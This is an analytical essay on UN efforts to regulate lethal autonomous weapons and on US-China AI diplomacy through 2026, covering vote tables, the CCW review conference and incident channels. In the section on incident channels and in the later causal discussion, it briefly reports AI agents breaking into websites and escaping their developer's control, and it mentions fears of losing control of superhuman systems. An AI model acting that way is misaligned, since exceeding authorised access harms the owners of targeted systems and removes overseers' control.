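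Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told a UN meeting in September 2026 that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026). According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the agreed text defines the weapons and is a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

More governments had meanwhile said they were ready to negotiate. Forty-two did so in a joint statement in September 2025. According to WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, the number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined together. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign coalition, counted 66 of the CCW's 128 members among them. Governments that join as a bloc within a few days have more likely coordinated than changed their minds one by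 one. Few of these governments build such weapons, so they gave up little by joining.

### The arguments

The humanitarian argument is that a machine should not decide whom to kill. Egypt told the First Committee in 2023 that an algorithm "must not be in full control of decisions that involve killing". The ICRC gives a more practical reason in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The person who switches on an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where, whereas a soldier who fires a rifle usually does.

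Supporters of a treaty also argue from the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These judgements depend on circumstances that a weapon's sensors may miss, and if the weapon gets them wrong, it may be unclear who is responsible. Russia draws the opposite conclusion from the same law. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) says that existing law applies fully to these weapons and does not need to be adapted, and adds, "We oppose any artificial prohibitions on the development and use of such systems".

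The security argument has been in the resolutions from the start. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the 2023 text included warnings about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. Guterres and Spoljaric made the shared-security argument directly that October, saying that clear international red lines "will benefit all States", as Computer Weekly reports.

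The warning about armed groups is the strongest part of this case, because it describes a harm that leading military powers would suffer too. Jamming the radio link to a pilot does not stop a drone that finds its own target. Armies want such drones for this reason, and a militia or a drug cartel would find them just as useful. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to such groups unless governments prohibit them (Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). But a treaty would bind states, so it would restrain armed groups only by reducing the weapons that states make, sell and lose. That could work for purpose-built military systems, but it would do much less about a hobby drone with target-recognition software, which a group can assemble from commercial parts.

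The claim about escalation is harder to judge. Supporters fear that autonomous forces facing each other could start or widen a fight before commanders understand what is happening. Russia told the First Committee that such weapons can reduce the probability of "errors and miscalculations". Both effects are plausible. Battlefield experience has not settled the matter, partly because it is often unclear from public information how much a human was involved in a particular attack.

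The opponents' main statements, Russia's explanation of 2024 and the American one of 2025, do not mention verification, although a remotely piloted drone can look exactly like an autonomous one. Russia objects to an earlier step in the shared-security argument because it thinks it would lose more than it would gain by giving up the weapons, and better inspection methods would not answer that objection.

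### How governments voted

Austria has led the sponsors of the resolutions. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions in the First Committee and the full Assembly, which differ in turnout. The states it names are from the 2023 committee vote and the 2024 and 2025 Assembly votes. The 2026 figure is the number in favour and comes from the ICRC and from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

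| Year | First Committee | General Assembly | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | China, Estonia, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, Ukraine |
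| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – | – | – |

The vote totals are weak evidence that governments changed their minds. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a forum post, explains that the 2024 total rose from 161 to 166 between the two votes because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their support in the Assembly. Differences of five or ten votes can therefore result from which delegations were present.

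Votes on single paragraphs are more informative than the vote on the whole resolution. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists them. The first operative paragraph of the Assembly's 2025 resolution concerns the challenges that the weapons raise. No state voted against it, and ten abstained. The third operative paragraph asks the CCW's members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Five states opposed it and 14 abstained, a total of 19, compared with 13 that opposed or abstained on the whole resolution. Some governments evidently accept the description of the danger but hesitate to negotiate about it.

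### Who switched, and why

India changed its vote the most. It voted against the resolution in committee in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted in favour in 2025. It had the same prime minister throughout, so a change of government cannot explain the shift, and it had no obvious new reason to fear the weapons more or less. Its own account suggests that bargaining changed its vote. *India's Explanation of Vote* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) acknowledged the sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns" and repeated that the CCW was the right forum.

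The 2024 resolution ordered consultations in New York, outside the CCW, as Klare describes in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. Ninety-six states attended them in May 2025. The 2025 resolution only encouraged "further exchanges", a retreat that Stop Killer Robots regretted in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

The softer text probably also explains why Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania abstained in 2024 but not in 2025. Before the 2025 vote, Britain, speaking for fifteen countries including these four, supported the expert group's work and insisted that any negotiations take place in the CCW without prejudging their outcome. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty that autumn because of the threat from Russia, so they are unlikely to have become more receptive to arguments for restraint. Poland, which was leaving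 the treaty for the same reason, also joined the British statement but still abstained.

#### The United States

The United States moved the other way, voting against the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025. It had neither opposed the 2023 and 2024 resolutions nor abstained, so it either supported them or did not vote. Reports that it switched from yes to no in 2025 are correct for a separate resolution on military AI, which it had supported in 2024 (Klare, 2025, in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

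The US delegation explained that the text on autonomous weapons "does not reflect what has been agreed to in the CCW" and that the New York consultations had been unhelpful. This does not fully account for the vote, because the United States had not opposed the 2024 resolution that created the consultations. Its vote hardened even though the text had become milder on this point.

A better explanation is that President Trump took office between the two votes. In the same session, his delegation voted against a resolution on the cluster munitions treaty, which is unrelated to AI, after years of abstaining. On the military AI resolution, the delegation gave a broader reason, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

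Israel went from abstaining to voting no in the same year, and Argentina, which had not abstained or opposed in 2024, abstained. Both have close ties to the Trump administration and neither had changed its own leader, so they may well have been following Washington. Some switches reveal little. Syria abstained in 2024, the Assad government fell six days later, and Syria was not among the abstainers in 2025.

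#### Ukraine

War experience led Ukraine to suspend the landmine treaty, but the country appears to have become more open to limits on autonomous weapons, even though it relies heavily on drones and needs them to work when Russia jams their signals. It abstained in a vote on autonomous weapons in December 2024 and was no longer among the abstainers a year later. In November 2026 it was among the countries that supported a CCW protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site that cites the Guardian.

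Ukraine may have been persuaded by the arguments, or it may fear what Russia's autonomous weapons will do. But it could also support a protocol at little risk. A protocol needs consensus, so Russia, as a member of the CCW, can block it. Ukraine would therefore not face a rule that Russia had refused to discuss, as happened with landmines. Backing the proposal also put Ukraine on the side of most European governments while Russia obstructed it. A better test of persuasion would be whether Ukraine accepted a limit on a drone that its army wanted to use.

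All these governments had heard the security argument before the first vote, and it changed little from one resolution to the next. It therefore cannot by itself explain why their votes changed in different directions. India and the Baltic states changed their votes when the text of the resolution changed, while the United States changed its vote after a change of government.

The October 2026 vote is somewhat more encouraging for supporters. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, which is more direct than the 2025 wording. The resolution received seven more votes in committee than the 2025 text, so the stronger request apparently did not drive supporters away. It may not have won over any sceptics, though, because differences in attendance could account for the seven extra votes.

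### Summits and resolutions on military AI

Most military AI consists of systems other than weapons, such as those that sort intelligence, plan logistics and advise commanders. Since 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea have promoted summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) alongside the UN talks. The summits ask governments only to endorse broad principles, so agreement should be easy.

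About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the call to action at the first summit on military AI, in The Hague in February 2023. Israel took part but did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia. About as many governments endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. Support from the leading military powers had thus fallen over three years. American support ended with the change of administration. China's leader had not changed, but China may have come to see the process as a Western one.

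The Netherlands and South Korea brought the subject of military AI to the General Assembly in 2024, and in 2025 they proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. Russia objected that the text promoted "an exclusively Western approach" and relied on a concept of responsible use unknown to the law of war (United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). Iran objected to the same concept because it feared that a few countries would monopolise the technology, a long-standing complaint about non-proliferation rules.

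The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records the vote as 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

A new resolution on AI in nuclear command split governments much more. It demands that humans keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons until states abolish those weapons. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

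Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons looks like the easiest shared interest of all, since no government wants a software error to start a nuclear war. Britain, France and the United States had said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their no votes in the General Assembly do not show that they reject human control. They may object to letting the Assembly make demands about their arsenals, or to the reference to abolishing nuclear weapons. A government can be convinced of a danger and still refuse a particular measure against it, so a no vote is imperfect evidence that an argument has failed.

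The Security Council has mostly been a forum for speeches on AI. Britain chaired its first meeting on the subject in July 2023. In September 2025, South Korea held a high-level open debate with about 80 member states and observers, at which Guterres said that "Humanity’s fate cannot be left to an algorithm". A year later, the United States opposed a global regulator in the Council. A binding Council decision on military AI is very unlikely for now, because the United States and Russia can veto any decision and both voted against even the exchange of views in Geneva.

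### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, about six weeks before Guterres's deadline and his departure from office. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that he sent a video message asking the delegates, from more than 120 states, to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting those negotiations.

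Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, 2026). Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings early in the week (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). Delegates negotiated through the last night and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

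Much of the argument was over a verb in the mandate. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". The members therefore settled on a word that Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives as "develop" and the Associated Press as "elaborate". The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol (Anews, 2026). Disputes over procedure also kept the conference from reviewing how members were carrying out the existing convention.

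Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, who runs the advocacy group Lex International, described the outcome as "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

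The new mandate is arguably progress. The 2023 mandate called for elements of an instrument, whereas the new one calls for the instrument itself and a recommendation on its legal status. The expert group had agreed on the elements by consensus, with Russia and the United States taking part, so the remaining dispute is more about whether to accept a duty than about what an autonomous weapon is. Talks that settle definitions first can move quickly if a major government later changes its mind.

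The argument that the talks amount to delay rests on what governments have accepted. So far, 163 states have voted for a resolution and about 100 have asked for binding rules, but the CCW as a whole has not agreed on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group also decides by consensus, so any member that blocked a treaty this year can block one in 2028. Meanwhile, armies will buy more of the weapons, which will make them harder to give up.

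### Whether this is deflective cooperation

The outcome resembles Mantilla's account of the 1970s, when sceptical states accepted weak rules to escape pressure for strong ones. An expert body does the work, reluctant states can block proposals because decisions require consensus, and every government can report an achievement. That history suggests judging a government by what it does once supporters of regulation have met its objection.

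Russia's objection to the forum was evidently not what stood in the way. In 2024 it complained that the sponsors were moving the subject from the CCW to New York. The sponsors then dropped further New York consultations, the expert group finished its work by consensus, and the seven states brought their proposal to the forum that Russia calls the only suitable one. Russia still opposed the proposal and held up the meetings. Yet "deflective" is not quite the right word for Russia, because, unlike the British negotiators of the 1970s, who pretended to want rules, it has said for years that it wants no new prohibitions and has voted accordingly.

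The American position is closer to the pattern. The United States told the First Committee in November 2025 that it wanted "a consensus outcome in 2026" in the CCW, but opposed binding rules there a year later. However, it never promised to accept a treaty, and it has an honest reason for preferring the CCW, since rules that the main military powers reject may achieve little. In the same week as the conference, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, so the administration apparently will endorse the principle when it doesn't lead to a multilateral treaty.

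China has been more ambiguous than either. It abstained in all three recorded votes, and in 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it defined these as weapons that nobody could switch off once started and that could learn beyond what their makers expected, which is so narrow that few armies would want one. Such a ban would resemble the one proposed in the 1970s on fragments that X-rays cannot detect.

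The governments most likely to be deflecting may be ones that have said much less. Because the talks run by consensus, a state that dislikes a treaty can support them in public as long as another state objects. Britain's group of fifteen praised the expert group and asked that nobody prejudge the outcome. That position suits both a government waiting for more evidence and one hoping that nothing will happen, and neither has to show its real view while Russia and the United States do the blocking. A vote would reveal more about where these governments stand. If the roughly 100 supporters are all CCW members, they exceed two thirds of the membership (86 states), the majority that was enough to settle the landmine treaty in Oslo.

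Supporters could therefore take the subject elsewhere, as Canada and Norway did with landmines and cluster munitions. The new mandate gives them a reason to wait, whether or not anyone intended it to, because a government that starts a rival process now will seem to be undermining talks that have just begun.

The draft that the expert group produces by 2028 should be easier to judge than the group's mandate. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. If the draft bans only weapons that could never be used lawfully, sceptics could sign it without changing their position, because it would take nothing from armies that intend to obey the law. A ban on drones that pick out people to attack would deny armies a weapon they are now trying to obtain.

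## The United States-China talks on AI

On 19 November 2026, two days before the Geneva conference ended without a mandate to negotiate, President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. American officials said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. This was the fourth understanding on AI between their governments in two years. None of the four limits what either country may build or gives either a way to check on the other. But American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, so the two governments could do more about the most advanced AI than the other 126 parties to the CCW combined.

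### From Geneva to Washington

President Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, summarizing a Chinese radio report in *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, wrote that China objected at the meeting to American restrictions on its AI sector. The White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI. The two governments held no second round under Biden.

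Biden and Xi made the first commitment themselves in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, when they agreed that humans would make the decision to use nuclear weapons. In CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, Robert Daly of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, conceded that this might sound obvious but called it the two countries' first nuclear agreement, although they had promised in 1998 not to aim their nuclear missiles at each other. Neither promise could be checked. The Lima commitment was also easy to make, because neither government was known to want a machine in charge of its arsenal, and for Xi such a machine would weaken the Communist Party's control over its most important weapons.

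When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed keeping the most advanced AI models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found that the meeting produced few major new deals of any kind and left strategic competition unchanged.

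The shared-security argument is easiest to make about non-state actors, but keeping powerful AI from them is hard. Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models for anyone to download, and a published model cannot be recalled. If Beijing took this goal seriously, it would have to restrict the open releases that have won its companies users around the world, while American companies that sell access to closed models would have to change much less.

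On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, met at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York, where the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. According to War on the Rocks (2026), Bessent said that "moving from opaque to more transparency" was very important between the two leading AI powers. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the AI discussion had not covered American export controls (UDN's *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制*). China had objected to those controls in Geneva two years earlier, so leaving them out probably made the talks easier.

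Xi then visited the White House. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI, with the next session due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's Commerce Ministry described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). The two governments had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, outside those consultations.

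### Shenzhen and after

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

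The Shenzhen summit went beyond his forecast by adding the understanding on military decisions, but fell short of it on guardrails. Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that nobody explained what they would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

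UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the dialogue and were preparing it within the trade consultations. Neither government appears to have announced that the session took place, so Bessent's speech remains the best public guide to what it was meant to cover.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami later in December. In September they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Disagreements among American officials had slowed progress, and the memorandum was still unfinished in early December (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)).

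### What each government said it had agreed

The Chinese and American accounts are similar for Lima and Washington but differ for Shenzhen. War on the Rocks quotes the Lima text and both governments' descriptions of the Washington meeting. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) gives the Chinese list of outcomes from Washington. For Shenzhen, *Trump says he and Xi want moderate AI rules* (Reuters) quotes China's embassy, and *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) covers a television interview in which Bessent gave the American version.

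| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same commitment |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI"; "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI"; "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
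| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Bessent, speaking on television) | The two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control" |

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is what the Trump administration now calls all AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI".

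In its own description of the Washington meeting, China said that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which is the shared-security argument. The list of outcomes that both sides published has only the neutral wording about risks and benefits. Beijing was apparently readier than Washington to present the talks as a joint effort against misuse, at least in public.

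The Shenzhen understanding is much less certain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi made a general call to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, nearly the same thing he had said at the White House in September. The report includes nothing specific about armed forces, so a Chinese officer relying only on his government's account would not learn that China had accepted a rule on military decisions.

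Even the American version is unclear, because Bessent described the rule differently within one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation" should start without a person. The widest version would cover a drone choosing its target. Under the narrowest, a general could order an offensive and let thousands of drones pick their own targets, because a person had launched the operation. Udinmwen points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. The word "involved" is also weaker than the "control" the two countries promised in Lima, since an officer who approves a computer's plan in ten seconds is involved in the decision but may not control it.

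US military planning does not suggest that the rule will restrict much. On 30 September, days after Xi's visit to Washington, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

On the scale of position changes, Lima, Beijing and Shenzhen all count as statements, the least demanding step. Shenzhen is the weakest of the three, because only one government has described the military commitment and it did so orally. The Washington dialogue is meant for exchanging views and is not a negotiating mandate. Only the incident channel could rank higher, because setting it up and using it would count as implementation, though of a light duty. Trump and Xi have broadened the subject from nuclear weapons to military operations in general, but they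 have not taken on a more demanding kind of commitment.

### What an incident channel can do

War on the Rocks classes the September measures as confidence-building rather than arms control, because they would neither restrain development nor change the balance of AI power, and they have no verification or enforcement. The closest model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which the Americans used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments added centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended these to cover computer attacks. President Obama used the system in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

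The case for such a channel in AI rests on a type of accident that has already occurred. OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion into critical infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI also nearly "started a war" between the United States and China this spring, during the American operation against Iran.

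How much a message would help depends on what it contains. Suppose an AI agent in China breaks into an American power company, and officials in Washington think there is an even chance that Beijing ordered it. Beijing replies that the agent was out of control. An innocent government might send that message 90 per cent of the time, but a guilty one might send it 60 per cent of the time, because denial is easy. The Americans should then lower their estimate of a deliberate attack only from 50 to 40 per cent. Now suppose that Beijing also sends the agent's logs and names its owner, and that a guilty government could produce such convincing evidence only 10 per cent of the time. The estimate should then fall to 10 per cent.

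These numbers are invented, but they show why a telephone line alone is of limited use. The logs that would reassure the other side may also reveal how a company's models work or which networks its agents can reach, which is a smaller version of the transparency-security trade-off. The two governments would need to agree in advance on what evidence to share.

The two governments have not yet said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which events would qualify and what each side would have to report. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the term includes a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

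Past agreements between the two countries give reason for caution. In September 2015 Xi and Obama promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets, and set up a hotline for cybercrime cases. American security firms saw less of this theft for a while, but by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has at times used silence to show displeasure, whereas Washington and Moscow each expected the other to answer their hotline.

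### Common danger and national advantage

American officials have described the talks both as a precaution against shared risks and as a step the United States can safely take because it is winning. Before Xi's visit in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). After the summit he told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress", that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that he did not want to open up American AI to a rival that was at least a year behind (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His second description of China's position contradicts the first and is closer to the usual fear about relative gains.

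Bessent has said that the talks were possible because the United States leads. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made a similar point in the AFP article carried by The Straits Times. He said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions, but that an arms control treaty on AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A country that feels secure in its lead can talk at little risk, but it also gives up the most by accepting a limit. If that confidence is why Washington agreed to talk, its interest may fade as Chinese models catch up, even though the dangers will have grown.

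After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the United States had to stay ahead in the AI race, but that an agreement to involve a human in launching a major operation had "nothing to do with competition". This is true of the narrowest version of the rule. No military gains much by letting software start a war, so both countries could promise not to without giving up much.

A rule requiring human control is harder for governments to accept when it covers decisions made during a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary does. An army that waits for a person to approve each important choice loses some of that speed, and it cannot tell whether the other side is waiting too. Liao supports clear rules on which decisions people must make, because commanders under pressure may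 otherwise come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also concedes that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or prolong a war. Without them, negotiators have little evidence that human control is worth the lost speed.

Bessent also used the danger from criminals and hackers to argue for American advantage. Frudd quotes him as saying that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. The first claim is wrong, at least as a general rule, since the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 used Anthropic's Claude Code. He could still be right about the best defence, because strong defensive tools help. But he treats misuse as a problem the United States can solve by staying ahead, whereas the shared-security argument holds only if no state can solve it alone.

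China also mixes warnings about AI's risks with the language of competition. In 2021 it published a position paper on military AI that warned of miscalculation, escalating conflicts and damage to strategic stability. Its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". A state that is behind also has a competitive reason to ask everyone to be careful, and China has not publicly offered to limit its own models first.

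### Why the talks advanced in 2026

Chinese statements on AI changed little over the year, while Trump's changed more. In late September he refused to slow down. On 19 November he told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but on the same day he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". The next day he announced the joint guardrails. An explanation therefore has to account mainly for the change in American statements over eight weeks and for the American proposal of 20 September that started the incident channel.

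Attacks and accidents fit the timing fairly well. The agents that escaped OpenAI's control, the false intelligence report in the spring and the autumn's rise in AI-enabled hacking all gave Washington reasons to want warnings from Beijing. KJZZ reports that a series of technology outages had put Trump under pressure and led him to replace the White House cyber director, although officials found no evidence that a cyberattack had caused them. One would also expect a worried government to ask for the incident channel. But Bessent drew the opposite lesson from the same attacks and called for American laboratories to stay ahead, so the incidents cannot have pushed the administration in only one direction.

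Heads of leading American AI companies were meanwhile arguing for slower development. Like a state, a company loses by slowing alone, so their appeals make most sense as requests for a rule that also binds China. Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council for common testing standards the day before Xi and Trump met in Washington. A few days later, Trump came close to directly refusing a slowdown in his remark about brakes. The executives may have had more influence on testing, which Bessent put on the agenda in November. They were also competing for influence with Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a supporter of selling American chips to China, who attended the summits in both Beijing and Washington.

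Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, published a well-known essay on 22 November, too late to have influenced Shenzhen. In it he warned that people were unlikely to keep control of systems a thousand times more capable than themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development. A government can impose a pause through domestic law without any agreement with China, but opponents will then ask what China is doing.

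The thaw in trade relations may instead explain the progress on AI. In 2025 the two countries fought over tariffs and rare earths until Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, that October. DigiChina's expert forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the Beijing summit as incremental progress in a de-escalation that had begun six months earlier. Bessent and He Lifeng led both the trade negotiations and the AI dialogue, and the September announcements included the incident channel alongside coal purchases and tariff cuts. Leaders who want a successful summit need something to announce, and an AI hotline is easy to agree on. Xi also has reason to keep relations calm because the Communist Party holds a leadership congress in 2027 (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*).

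The thaw explains the leaders' meeting better than it explains their discussion of AI. The two governments also discussed AI at Lima, in a much colder period, when Trump was about to take office and promising a 60 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Good relations have not been enough to finish the military memorandum. The two sides reached the Shenzhen understanding three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, which at least shows that a dispute over technology does not automatically stop them from discussing its dangers.

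Unofficial talks between experts began well before the official ones. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing started a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Its participants have included retired general John Allen, then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In 2020 the two wrote jointly about how their countries could reduce the risks of military AI. At a separate meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers agreed on red lines that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without human approval or helping people make weapons of mass destruction.

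The talks had gone on for seven years, so they cannot explain why governments moved in 2026. They may explain what the governments agreed on once they wanted an agreement. This would match Evangelista's account of the Cold War scientists, whose proposals changed Soviet policy only when a leader was looking for them. The evidence that the talks had this influence is thin, because "human control" was already common in UN debates and could have reached officials by many routes.

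Vaynman's theory of political volatility would also predict an agreement about now. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and on 24 November China opened an investigation into a fourth member of the Politburo, the party's top body. But Chinese observers do not seem to have found Trump less predictable. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the election had not changed his basic approach to China. The theory also concerns formal agreements, with inspections or regular reports, and the two governments have produced neither.

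All of these influences could have acted together. Internal papers would be the best evidence of how much each one mattered, especially any that American officials wrote before the proposal of 20 September. Until those papers appear, the governments' behaviour over the next few months will give some indication.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Attacks and accidents | The two sides define an "incident" using cases from 2026, and put their cyber or military agencies on the line |
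| Appeals from AI executives | The talks adopt something the companies asked for that recent incidents did not require, such as common tests before release |
| Trade thaw | The dialogue and the channel lapse if the trade truce does |
| Unofficial expert dialogue | An agreed text uses definitions or limits that the expert groups had already worked out |
| American lead | Washington loses interest in the talks as Chinese models draw level |

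The trade truce offers the earliest test. It expires on 10 January 2027, and in late November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including a rate of 20 per cent on China (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). If the truce collapses and officials still respond through the AI channel, concern about accidents is probably real on both sides. If Trump and Xi extend the truce in Miami and publish another sentence about human control, outsiders will learn very little. A written definition of a "major" military action would be more informative, because writing it would require each government to ask its armed forces what they were prepared to give up.

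## When security arguments lead to controls on rivals

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced AI chips in other countries. It took effect three days later, on the day Trump and Xi reached their understanding in Shenzhen. Washington defended the rule on national security grounds, and campaigners for AI treaties also appeal to national security. A critic could therefore accept all the campaigners' warnings about AI and still object that such warnings lead governments to deny the technology to others, but seldom to restrain themselves.

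### What calling AI a threat permits

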